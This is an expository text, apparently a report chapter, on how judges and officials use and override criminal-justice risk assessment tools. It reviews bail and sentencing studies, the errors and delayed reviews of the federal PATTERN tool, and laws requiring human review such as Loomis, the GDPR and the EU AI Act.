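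Green and Chen also found that participants could not reliably judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the tool's. They therefore had no sound basis for choosing which estimates to reject. The tool's estimate lowered the false positive rate for both black and white defendants, but its influence differed by race among high-risk defendants. Green later used such findings in an argument about laws that require human oversight.

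In another experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. Changing predictions so rarely limits both the harm from a bad tool and the benefit from a good one.

### How judges rank defendants

Judges know more than online participants, but their decisions are harder to score. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with the predictions of a machine-learning model that the judges had never seen. They used differences in leniency between judges who received similar cases, the approach that Ludwig and Mullainathan describe.

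As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results, the judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges detained additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest. In simulations, releasing people according to the model's ranking could cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or detention by up to 41.9%.

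Many of the judges' errors were related to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did. The model reproduced the judges' usual habits without their variation from case to case, so much of that variation was probably noise.

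These judges did not have the model's scores, so the study shows how much room there was for improvement but not what judges do when they have a score.

### Sixty-two bail judges

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from a large mid-Atlantic city. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided there between October 2016 and March 2020. The city developed its own risk assessment tool, which gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only for defendants who score 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

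The judges see these scores in a report that also contains facts the tool ignores, such as the defendant's address and details of the charge. They usually decide before the hearing, which takes place by video and generally lasts less than five minutes. They overrode the tool in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

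A judge may override a tool because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. If 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have committed misconduct, the judge's choice of whom to release produced three extra cases. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the tool does would produce no extra cases, however strict or lenient she was, because she would release the same people as the tool.

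### Filling in the missing outcomes

The outcome is missing for any of the 80 lowest-scoring people whom this judge detained, a problem known as selective labels. If the researchers had assumed either the best or the worst about every detained person, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

They narrowed this range by using the court's shift schedule. Defendants arrested at the same time and place get whichever judge is on shift, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. For everyone with a risk score below a given cutoff, they plotted the share that each judge released and the rate of misconduct among those released. They then drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

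For example, suppose that judges who release 80% of a low-scoring group see misconduct in 15% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14.5%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at full release. This is the estimated misconduct rate if a court released everyone in the group, as the tool would with that cutoff. Repeating the procedure for many cutoffs gives the tool's expected results at every release rate found among the judges.

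The method is credible here because the line does not have to extend far. For many of the low-scoring groups, at least one judge released everybody. But the result depends on the shape of the line. Across all defendants, a straight line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7%, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, and a more flexible curve gives 13.5%. In a more cautious version, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the worst and best cases beyond that point. Even then, at least 87% of judges did worse than the tool.

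### What the overrides achieved

In the main analysis, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool, which amounts to about 300 additional offences a year. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The standard error of that estimate is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 40% and 97%.

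The estimates for individual judges are also noisy, and Angelova and colleagues use them mainly to calculate shares of the whole group. But the differences between judges persist. A judge whose record was one percentage point worse than another's in the first half of their cases was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

Releasing every defendant would have produced a lower misconduct rate among those released (14.7%) than the judges' decisions did (15.9%). Total misconduct would still have been higher, because more people would have been released. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those committed misconduct. If all 100 had been released, about 15 would have.

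The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. Banning all overrides would therefore remove some good decisions, though it would reduce errors in this court on average.

### What set the better judges apart

The researchers divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group by how likely each judge was to do worse than the tool. Compared with the tool, the stronger group lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points and the weaker group raised it by 3.5. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and for people with similar scores. They did not differ significantly in experience, sex, race, political affiliation or legal training. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but this is weak evidence because the study covered only 62 judges.

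Both groups also used the tool's inputs in almost the same way. For example, both were 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than the risk score alone would suggest. To see what else mattered, Angelova and colleagues built a model for each group that predicted its decisions from these inputs. The two models performed about equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. The stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

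The difference between the groups therefore probably came from how they used information that the tool lacked. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people despite a pretrial officer's warning, which does predict misconduct. In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the stronger judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

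Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed.

These findings fit the argument that a reviewer needs information from outside the tool, but they show that having it is not enough. Every judge received the same kind of report, and most would have done better by ignoring the extra facts. When the researchers added the facts from the reports to their models, they could explain only about 1 of the 3.5 points by which the weaker group fell short and almost none of the stronger group's advantage. Nobody yet knows exactly what the best judges noticed, so it would be hard to teach to the others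 or add to the tool.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

All the judges in that city saw the scores, so the study cannot show how they would have decided without them. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, could compare decisions made with and without scores. At a defendant's first hearing, court officials there choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. For two and a half years, half of the eligible defendants, chosen at random, had a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at that hearing, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). Local rules turned the PSA's scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, and the officials were free to reject it.

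*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 of these cases, all first arrests. Kosuke Imai, one of the researchers, had also led an earlier analysis of the trial. The study compared a judge without the PSA, a judge with it, and the PSA's recommendation alone. It counted a decision as wrong if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who was then arrested again, or set cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again if given a signature bond.

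Selective labels hide the second kind of error, but the trial's design lets researchers measure how the PSA changes the number of such errors. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each half of the trial. Because they were assigned at random, about the same number in each half, say 750, would avoid arrest if given a signature bond. If judges without the PSA give signature bonds to 600 of these people, they set bail needlessly for the other 150. If judges with the PSA give them to 610, that number falls to 140. The difference would still be 10 if the unknown total were 700, because the total cancels out.

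Judges who had the PSA agreed with its recommendation about 6 percentage points more often than judges who did not, but the rates of both kinds of error did not differ significantly. Nor was there a significant effect among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants. The trial could easily have missed an improvement of 2 points, because with about 945 cases in each half, the difference between error rates near 20% has a margin of error of about 4 points.

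No group of defendants had the PSA's recommendation carried out automatically, so the researchers could calculate only a range for its performance. The uncertainty comes from cases where the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge set bail. When the judge gave a signature bond against the PSA's advice, the outcome is on record. The PSA was generally stricter than the judges, so most disagreements were of this second type and the range was narrow enough to be useful.

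Even allowing for the missing outcomes, the PSA alone would have set needless bail more often than the judges did. The difference in wrongly given signature bonds was generally not significant. If a needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest, the data favour the judge deciding without the PSA. Below that ratio the evidence is inconclusive, and it did not favour the PSA alone at any ratio the researchers tried.

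They also searched for when showing judges the PSA would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with high scores on all three of its scales, which would have reduced the error rate by only one percentage point. Llama 3, an open language model from Meta that is now well behind the best systems, also set unnecessary bail more often than the judges did when given the same facts as the PSA.

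Ben-Michael and colleagues present these figures, which are based on about 40% of the cases in the trial, as an illustration of their method. Dane County began providing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020, four years before its Community Justice Council heard the final results, according to the council's *2024 Year in Review*.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

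In the mid-Atlantic city most judges did worse than the tool, while in Dane County the judges seemed to do better. This is partly because the two comparisons treat strictness differently. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so their result depends only on which defendants were released. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judges with the PSA's recommendations, which were stricter. A stricter system will set bail needlessly more often even if it ranks defendants just as well. If Dane County had relaxed the local rules that turn scores into recommendations, the PSA alone might have performed better.

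The Dane County result is therefore evidence against automatically following those recommendations, but much weaker evidence that judges there predict better than the PSA's scores do. The studies also covered different tools and courts, and the officials in Dane County may have been more skilled.

Other evidence confirms that judges respond to recommendations, at least in close cases. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% among borderline defendants. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, so it can change the decision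 without changing what the judge believes about the defendant. A judge who releases someone against a tool's advice may expect more blame if things go wrong, while a judge who follows the advice can point to the tool.

### Sentencing in Virginia and federal probation

Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, mainly so that judges could send fewer low-risk people to prison. In an early version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that recidivism fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what one would expect if they were becoming dependent on the tool.

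The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, defendants' age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the recommendations implied, while black defendants received longer ones.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool, and found that sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. The simulation is weaker evidence than the study of the 62 judges because they assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which may understate the increase in reoffending.

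Overrides by federal probation officers are easier to evaluate, because the people they assess are already in the community and their later arrests can be observed. Officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment and may change the risk level it assigns. Thomas Cohen, Christopher Lowenkamp and colleagues found in *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020) that nearly all of these changes raised the person's level, and many placed people convicted of sex offences in the highest levels of supervision. The adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

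A higher level also brings closer supervision, which could prevent some offences and bring others to light, so the override itself can affect the outcome. Even so, the one-sided pattern is easier to explain as caution than as officers correcting a tool that errs in both directions. An officer is more likely to face criticism for a serious crime by someone under light supervision than for watching a harmless person too closely.

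### The evidence as a whole

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a 2019 analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues that combined 22 observational studies. It found that the odds of detention or imprisonment were 37% lower with a tool and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. If half the people in a court would be locked up without a tool, the first figure implies that about 39% would be with one. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the Dane County trial, which has the strongest design, found no effect on the judges' errors.

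The review also finds little sign that judges rely too heavily on scores. In these American courts, frequent overrides are a more visible problem than uncritical acceptance. Dutch probation officers, by contrast, were urged in training to stay close to OxRec's result. How people treat a score seems to depend on the rules, training and expectations around it, so evidence about judges in one court is a poor guide to how officers in another system will act.

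### Aims other than prediction

An override is not necessarily an error. Judges may have aims that the tool ignores, so a judge can accept a risk estimate and still have a good reason to depart from the recommendation. At sentencing, for example, the law expects judges to consider how serious the crime was and how much the offender is to blame. We can therefore infer a judge's prediction from a decision only if we know everything else the judge was trying to achieve, a difficulty researchers call the omitted payoff problem.

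The difficulty is clearest with young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so a risk tool gives them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges systematically gave young defendants shorter sentences than their risk would suggest. A judge who does this for a 19-year-old may fully agree that he is likely to reoffend, so a researcher would be wrong to record the decision as a failed prediction.

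The objection is weaker for bail cases like those Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law in that city lets judges consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. To account for the possibility that judges care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, the researchers weighted each kind by its estimated cost to society. With these weights, 91% of judges did worse than the tool, almost the same share as before. When the researchers grouped cases by the defendant's race, age or education, or by the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to have smaller racial gaps in their decisions, so the less accurate judges were probably not trading accuracy for racial fairness.

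These checks cannot exclude every other aim. For example, a judge might release people who would otherwise lose a job or leave children without care, and the checks could miss this because such defendants are spread across all the groups. Angelova and colleagues accept that if judges pursue aims the law forbids, the results show that judges fail to carry out their legal mandate, but not necessarily that they predict badly. However, no legitimate aim explains why judges would detain more people after hearing about a violent crime committed by someone unconnected to the defendant.

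Another approach is to assume as little as possible about what judges want. In 2024, Ashesh Rambachan used the data that Kleinberg and colleagues had used to look for decisions that would be mistaken under a wide range of aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that he estimated at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing these judges' decisions with an algorithm's in the cases where they erred would have improved outcomes. Whether replacing all their decisions would have been better depended on how one weighs detention against misconduct.

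Given this objection, neither an override rate nor even a higher rate of reoffending after overrides proves that judges are wrong. A court can learn more if it asks judges to state whether they are disputing a recorded fact, the estimated risk or the recommended response to it. The court can check disputed facts against documents and disputed risk estimates against later outcomes, while the appropriate response is a question of law and policy. Courts do not routinely keep such records. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) evaluated one court's use of the PSA in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, and recommended that the court clarify its override procedures and start monitoring how overrides affect decisions.

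## The US federal prisons' PATTERN tool: yearly checks required by statute

Most agencies decide for themselves whether to re-examine a risk tool, but the law requires it in US federal prisons. The First Step Act, which Congress passed with bipartisan support in December 2018, ordered the Attorney General to introduce a risk assessment system for all federal prisoners and to review, validate and publish it every year. The system is called the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN). The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hires outside researchers to review it.

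The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reprints the Act's list of what a review must cover. The list includes any changes to the tool, a statistical validation, a check that the tool uses facts a prisoner can change, and a comparison of reoffending rates among similarly classified people from different demographic groups. Nothing on the list requires a check of the software or of individual prisoners' records.

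### From points to days

PATTERN has two scales for men and two for women, one predicting any reoffending within three years of release and the other predicting violent reoffending. Any reoffending means a new arrest, apart from minor traffic offences, or a return to federal prison. The scales use up to 15 facts, including age, criminal history, disciplinary reports, education and completed programmes. Each scale puts the prisoner in a minimum, low, medium or high risk category, and the higher of the two becomes the prisoner's overall category.

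Suppose a 35-year-old man is in prison for a non-violent offence. On the general scale he gets 21 points for his age, 16 for a moderate criminal record and 1 for an old disciplinary report. He loses 2 for a high-school diploma and 3 for completing a programme. His total is 33, which falls in the low category, currently 6 to 39. He scores 16 on the violence scale, which is also low, so his overall category is low.

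Prisoners whose offence does not disqualify them earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they take part in approved programmes or activities, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Those in the minimum and low categories earn another 5 days if their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments. After 360 days of participation, the man would have 180 days of credit, compared with 120 if he were medium risk.

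The category also affects whether he can use the credits to leave early. The Regulatory Review's *Addressing an Algorithmic PATTERN of Bias* (2022) explains that early release is open only to people rated minimum or low risk. They can move sooner to home confinement or similar custody, or begin supervised release up to 12 months early. The Act makes an exception for people in higher categories if a warden approves their individual petition.

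### What the first review found

The Act gave the Justice Department 210 days to develop and release the tool, and a government shutdown used up part of that time. After public comment and revision, the Federal Bureau of Prisons began scoring prisoners with version 1.2 in January 2020. That August, the National Institute of Justice hired Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque to review it. They had the developers' data and code, and within months they found two sets of errors.

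The first set of errors was in the published scoring rules, which had the wrong points for three items and a wrong cutoff. On the women's violence scale, for example, the points for criminal history were doubled, so a woman with the longest kind of record got 20 points instead of 10, enough on its own to put her in the medium category. These were implementation errors, because the Bureau was applying different numbers from those the developers had tested.

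The second set of errors was in the data used to estimate the weights. The developers had counted each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed work programme, and had counted joining a programme as completing it. They had also used people's age at release, while prison staff enter age at the time of assessment. When the reviewers corrected the data and re-estimated the formula, 37 of the 60 weights (15 items on each of four scales) changed.

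The reviewers and the Bureau's researchers then separately applied the old and corrected formulas to the 130,669 people in custody on 28 November 2020. The risk category changed for 14,170 of them. NPR's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release* (2022) reported that about 14,000 people had ended up in the wrong category, a figure that evidently comes from this comparison.

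The change did not affect most of these people's eligibility for early release. Only 5,478 crossed the line between low and medium risk. The corrected formula moved 2,893 of them down to low risk and 2,585 up to medium or high, so the errors had helped almost as many people as they had harmed.

Scoring by hand caused a larger problem. The Bureau's researchers wrote a program that calculated scores from its databases, and compared the results with the categories that staff had recorded. More than 20% differed, or over 26,000 people in a population of 130,669, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). Staff had entered only the final category in the computer, so the researchers had to collect paper forms to find the errors. Mistakes were most common on complicated items, such as disciplinary reports and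 programmes.

A yearly check of the AUC would not have exposed these errors. The developers had reported AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79 for version 1.2, and the corrected formula scored 0.75 to 0.78 on people released in the same two years. A tool with many slightly wrong weights can rank people about as well as a correct one and still put one person in ten in a different category. The reviewers found the errors by reading the code and recalculating scores, as the Dutch inspectorate later did with OxRec.

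### How long correction took

When the National Institute of Justice first posted its review on 20 January 2021, it wrote that the Bureau would reassess all 14,170 people. In a revised version, it reduced the number to the 1,745 people whose category had changed because of the errors in the scoring rules, whom the Bureau was to reassess by the end of February. The Institute explained that the Attorney General had not yet approved the new weights.

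The Bureau therefore kept using weights that the department knew were faulty. The reviewers rebuilt the formula with corrected data. This version, 1.3, came into use in May 2022, more than 15 months after the first review and over two years after the Bureau began scoring prisoners.

The Bureau ended hand scoring sooner, in August 2021. Its technology office and its researchers each wrote a scoring program in a different language and adjusted the two until they gave the same results. The Bureau then updated each prisoner's score at the next scheduled review instead of recalculating everyone's at once.

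The department argued that the errors did limited harm because the pandemic had stopped many of the programmes in which prisoners earn credits. That is plausible for credits, but during the pandemic the Bureau also used PATTERN scores, among other factors, to choose people for home confinement. The first review does not estimate how many people lost that chance because of the errors.

With version 1.3, the Attorney General also changed the cutoffs on the general scales. The original plan was to count men with 12 to 32 points as low risk, which would have made the invented man, with 33, medium risk. The new range of 6 to 39 made him low risk without any change in his record or estimated chance of reoffending. The department estimated that 36% more Black men and 26% more Hispanic men might qualify as minimum or low risk, according to NPR's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding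 who's released from prison* (2022). The department did not change the violence scales, which it called an essential check for public safety.

### What revalidation measures

The latest published review, from August 2024, covers 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. Based on each person's last score before release, the four scales had AUCs of 0.745 to 0.776. These are higher than those for COMPAS in Broward County and RisCanvi in Catalonia, though AUCs from different populations are only roughly comparable.

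The review also compares people's risk categories with whether they reoffended. On the men's general scale, 9.6% of those in the minimum category reoffended within three years, compared with 31.4% in the low, 58.9% in the medium and 77.5% in the high category. If medium and high count as predictions of reoffending, the scale wrongly flagged 29% of the men who did not reoffend and missed 30% of those who did. With the same cutoff, the women's general scale wrongly flagged 11% and missed 64%.

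The results for men on the general scale differ widely by race and ethnicity. The last column compares each group's chance of reoffending with that of white men who had the same score.

| Group | Wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed | Difference from white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19% | 37% | – |
| Black | 41% | 23% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic | 23% | 39% | 4.3 points lower |
| Asian | 12% | 37% | 9.3 points lower |
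| Native American | 41% | 25% | 12.5 points higher |

The first two columns partly reflect different rates of reoffending, as in the dispute over COMPAS. The last column is better evidence of model error because it shows that the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. For Black men, the gap has grown from not statistically significant among people released in 2014 and 2015 to about 2 percentage points for 2016 and 3 for 2017. The gap is reversed on the violence scale, where Black men were 4.9 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score.

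In its December 2021 review, the National Institute of Justice calculated how many points would remove the gaps on the men's general scale. For the people released in 2014 and 2015, this would have required subtracting 1.4 points from Black men's scores, 3.4 from Hispanic men's and 13.5 from Asian men's, and adding 15.2 to Native American men's. These adjustments are easy to calculate, but applying them would mean scoring people by race, which raises constitutional concerns about equal protection.

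Some of the gap may come from missing records. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest information to the national system. Native American prisoners may therefore have incomplete criminal histories and scores that are too low. Raising the scores of all Native American prisoners would correct the average but penalise those whose records are complete.

### One prisoner's record

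Everyone in the published validation samples left prison before the Bureau began using PATTERN. The reviewers calculated these people's scores afterwards from the Bureau's data, so the AUCs measure the performance of the formula, not of the scores that staff gave to prisoners.

The reviews also do not compare the databases with court records. If someone entered seven criminal history points for the invented man instead of the correct five, the error would raise his score by 8 points to 41 and move him from the low to the medium category. Recalculating his score would give 41 again, because both programs read the same incorrect entry.

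Differences in definition can also persist after a review finds them. The Bureau counts prisoners on a waiting list for high-school equivalency classes as enrolled, but the developers did not. This changes a score by 3 points on the women's general scale and 1 point on the others. The National Institute of Justice reported the difference in 2023 and again in 2024.

Late assessments are another gap. Men's general scores fell by an average of 7.5 points between their first and last assessments, and 30.5% of the men moved to a lower risk category. Someone who has completed several programmes may therefore need a new assessment to qualify for early release. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Federal Prisons* (2023) that the Bureau had no reliable data on whether it completed assessments on time.

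A prisoner who suspects an error can at least work out how much it raises his score. The points are public, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) provides them as a fill-in form, *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*. The hypothetical prisoner could add up his points, show staff the court record and point out that the correction would make him low risk. Glenn Rodríguez, who disputed an answer on his COMPAS form in New York, had no such list of points.

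If staff refuse, he can use the Bureau's general grievance procedure, which leads from the warden to a regional director and then to the Bureau's general counsel. He can then try a federal court. There seem to be no published figures on how many prisoners challenge their PATTERN scores or how many succeed. A wrong conviction date should be fairly easy to prove. An objection to the weights is much less likely to succeed, because prison staff cannot change a formula that the Attorney General has approved.

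The law article *The First Step Act* points out that most states use risk-prediction algorithms only as guidelines, while the Act gives PATTERN a decisive role. The article argues that the Act may therefore have given early release constitutional protection. If courts agreed, the Bureau would probably have to offer prisoners a fair way to contest the facts behind their scores.

### Criticism, and reviews that fell behind

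Aamra Ahmad of the American Civil Liberties Union told NPR that no technical fix could make PATTERN safe and fair, and urged the department to suspend the tool until it could address the concerns. She pointed out that PATTERN had put 7% of Black people in the minimum-risk category, compared with 21% of white people. The gaps between people with the same score support part of her case more strongly than these percentages do.

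The department accepts that the disparities are a problem and says it could reduce some of them, though with drawbacks such as less accurate predictions. Melissa Hamilton, a law professor who studies risk assessment, thought the tool might be worth saving because the alternative is decisions by people, who have their own biases. She also criticised the 2022 cutoffs, which helped men more than women even though women reoffend less.

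One proposed improvement is to predict new convictions instead of arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol. In September 2023 the Bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect the necessary data. A year later, the National Institute of Justice could not say when the data would be ready.

The reviews have become less frequent. They appeared in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, so the intervals grew from 11 months to 15 and then 17. In January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page listed none after August 2024. The next review was supposed to be the first to include people whom the Bureau had scored with PATTERN before their release.

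The Act sets no end date for the yearly review, but a separate duty to report to Congress lasts only five years, according to the Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report April 2022* (2022). In a 2026 report, also titled *Federal Prisons*, GAO suggested that Congress consider extending the reporting duty. GAO also made six recommendations to the Bureau, several of them about better data collection, and the Bureau accepted them all.

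It is also unclear whether the tool has changed. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the Justice Department's 2025 list of its AI systems describes PATTERN as "agentic AI" in use since July 2025. That description does not fit a points formula in use since January 2020. The entry may be a mistake, but if the department has added new software, no published review has tested it.

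In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a First Step Act Office, which will oversee the calculation of credits and monitor compliance with the Act. The announcement does not mention PATTERN or its missing reviews.

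## Laws that require a human reviewer, and the case for institutional oversight

Congress ordered yearly reviews of PATTERN, but most legal rules on risk tools rely on a person to consider the score and make the decision. The best-known American rule comes from State v. Loomis, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing. The relevant European Union laws are the General Data Protection Regulation and the Artificial Intelligence Act.

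### Loomis and the written warnings

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores, which were in the high-risk range on all three scales. The judge cited the scores among other reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

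In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis challenged the use of a risk score in his sentencing. He argued that he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score described a group instead of him, and that the formula improperly took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments, reasoning that he could check his own answers and the public records behind the other entries, and that the judge had enough independent reasons for the sentence. Loomis could therefore look for input errors, but he could not find an implementation error or learn which inputs mattered.

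The court did set conditions. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that contains COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the company treats the formula as a trade secret, so nobody can see how it weighs the facts;
- the scores rely on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual;
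- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin;
- some studies have asked whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- its developers designed it for decisions that prison authorities make after sentencing.

These warnings were accurate, but a judge can do little with them. A judge who knows that COMPAS may overestimate the risk posed by minority defendants still does not know by how much, or whether it has done so for the defendant in court. The conditions are also difficult to apply. The court allowed judges to use scores when considering whether a low-risk offender could avoid prison, which is hard to separate from deciding whether to imprison someone. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The ruling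 did not make anyone responsible for checking the software.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A separate directive sets a similar rule for authorities that investigate crimes or carry out sentences.

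The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an agency could have an employee sign off on every automated result. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have no effective protection, because only SCHUFA could explain the score, and it would not have to do so.

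The same reasoning could apply to risk scores in criminal justice, though the ruling sets no percentage for how often a decision-maker must follow a score. In the German case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Dutch probation officers departed from OxRec's category in 22% of cases, and researchers at VU Amsterdam concluded that the tool was not decisive, so it is unclear whether the reasoning would apply to OxRec.

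A test based on how strongly people rely on a score also has a weakness, because frequent overrides help show that a human is making the decision but not that the human is making it well. The 62 bail judges in the American study often departed from their tool, and most did worse than it would have done. In advice on Article 22 that the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid cites, the Dutch data protection authority asks for more than a willingness to depart from the tool. It says a reviewer must know how the automated process works and be able to judge whether its result is right in the particular case.

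In 2025 the Court of Justice added that people affected by an automated decision are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. A European prisoner whose score counted as an automated decision could therefore seek an explanation directly. By contrast, in the New York case over COMPAS, the plaintiffs' expert could study the formula but could not show it to the plaintiffs.

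### The ban on predicting crime, and its exception

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others that it classifies as high-risk. *Article 5*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bans using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to that crime.

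The ban is based on the presumption of innocence. The European Commission's *Recital 42* page reproduces the Act's explanation that people should be judged on what they have actually done. It lists place of residence, number of children and level of debt among the characteristics that are not enough by themselves to judge someone on. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a think tank analysis, stresses that the ban is narrow and covers only crime predictions based on profiling or personality alone.

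According to the Dutch inspectorate, OxRec at first sight fits the definition of a banned system, because it uses profiling to predict whether people will offend. The inspectorate concluded that the ban does not apply, because the probation officer's final estimate does not rest on profiling alone. But the inspectorate also warned that the officer's judgment might not be independent enough, since the training material and the order of steps in the software encouraged officers to follow the tool. If officers simply adopted OxRec's category, the argument for the exemption would be much weaker. Even though the ban does not apply, the inspectorate found that the use of OxRec broke the GDPR and, because of the neighbourhood and income questions, the prohibition of discrimination.

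### What the AI Act requires of reviewers

Tools that the ban does not cover can still be high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk systems (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) includes AI systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending when the assessment is not based solely on profiling. The European Commission's examples include a risk assessment system for judges in criminal proceedings. The list does not explicitly mention decisions about which reports of child abuse to investigate, so a European version of Allegheny County's tool might fall outside it.

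Adding a human reviewer does not remove a tool from the high-risk category. The Act exempts some listed systems that have little influence on decisions, but never those that profile people. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) has a section on human involvement, and Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the draft as saying that a reviewer who cannot in practice overturn the result does not affect the classification.

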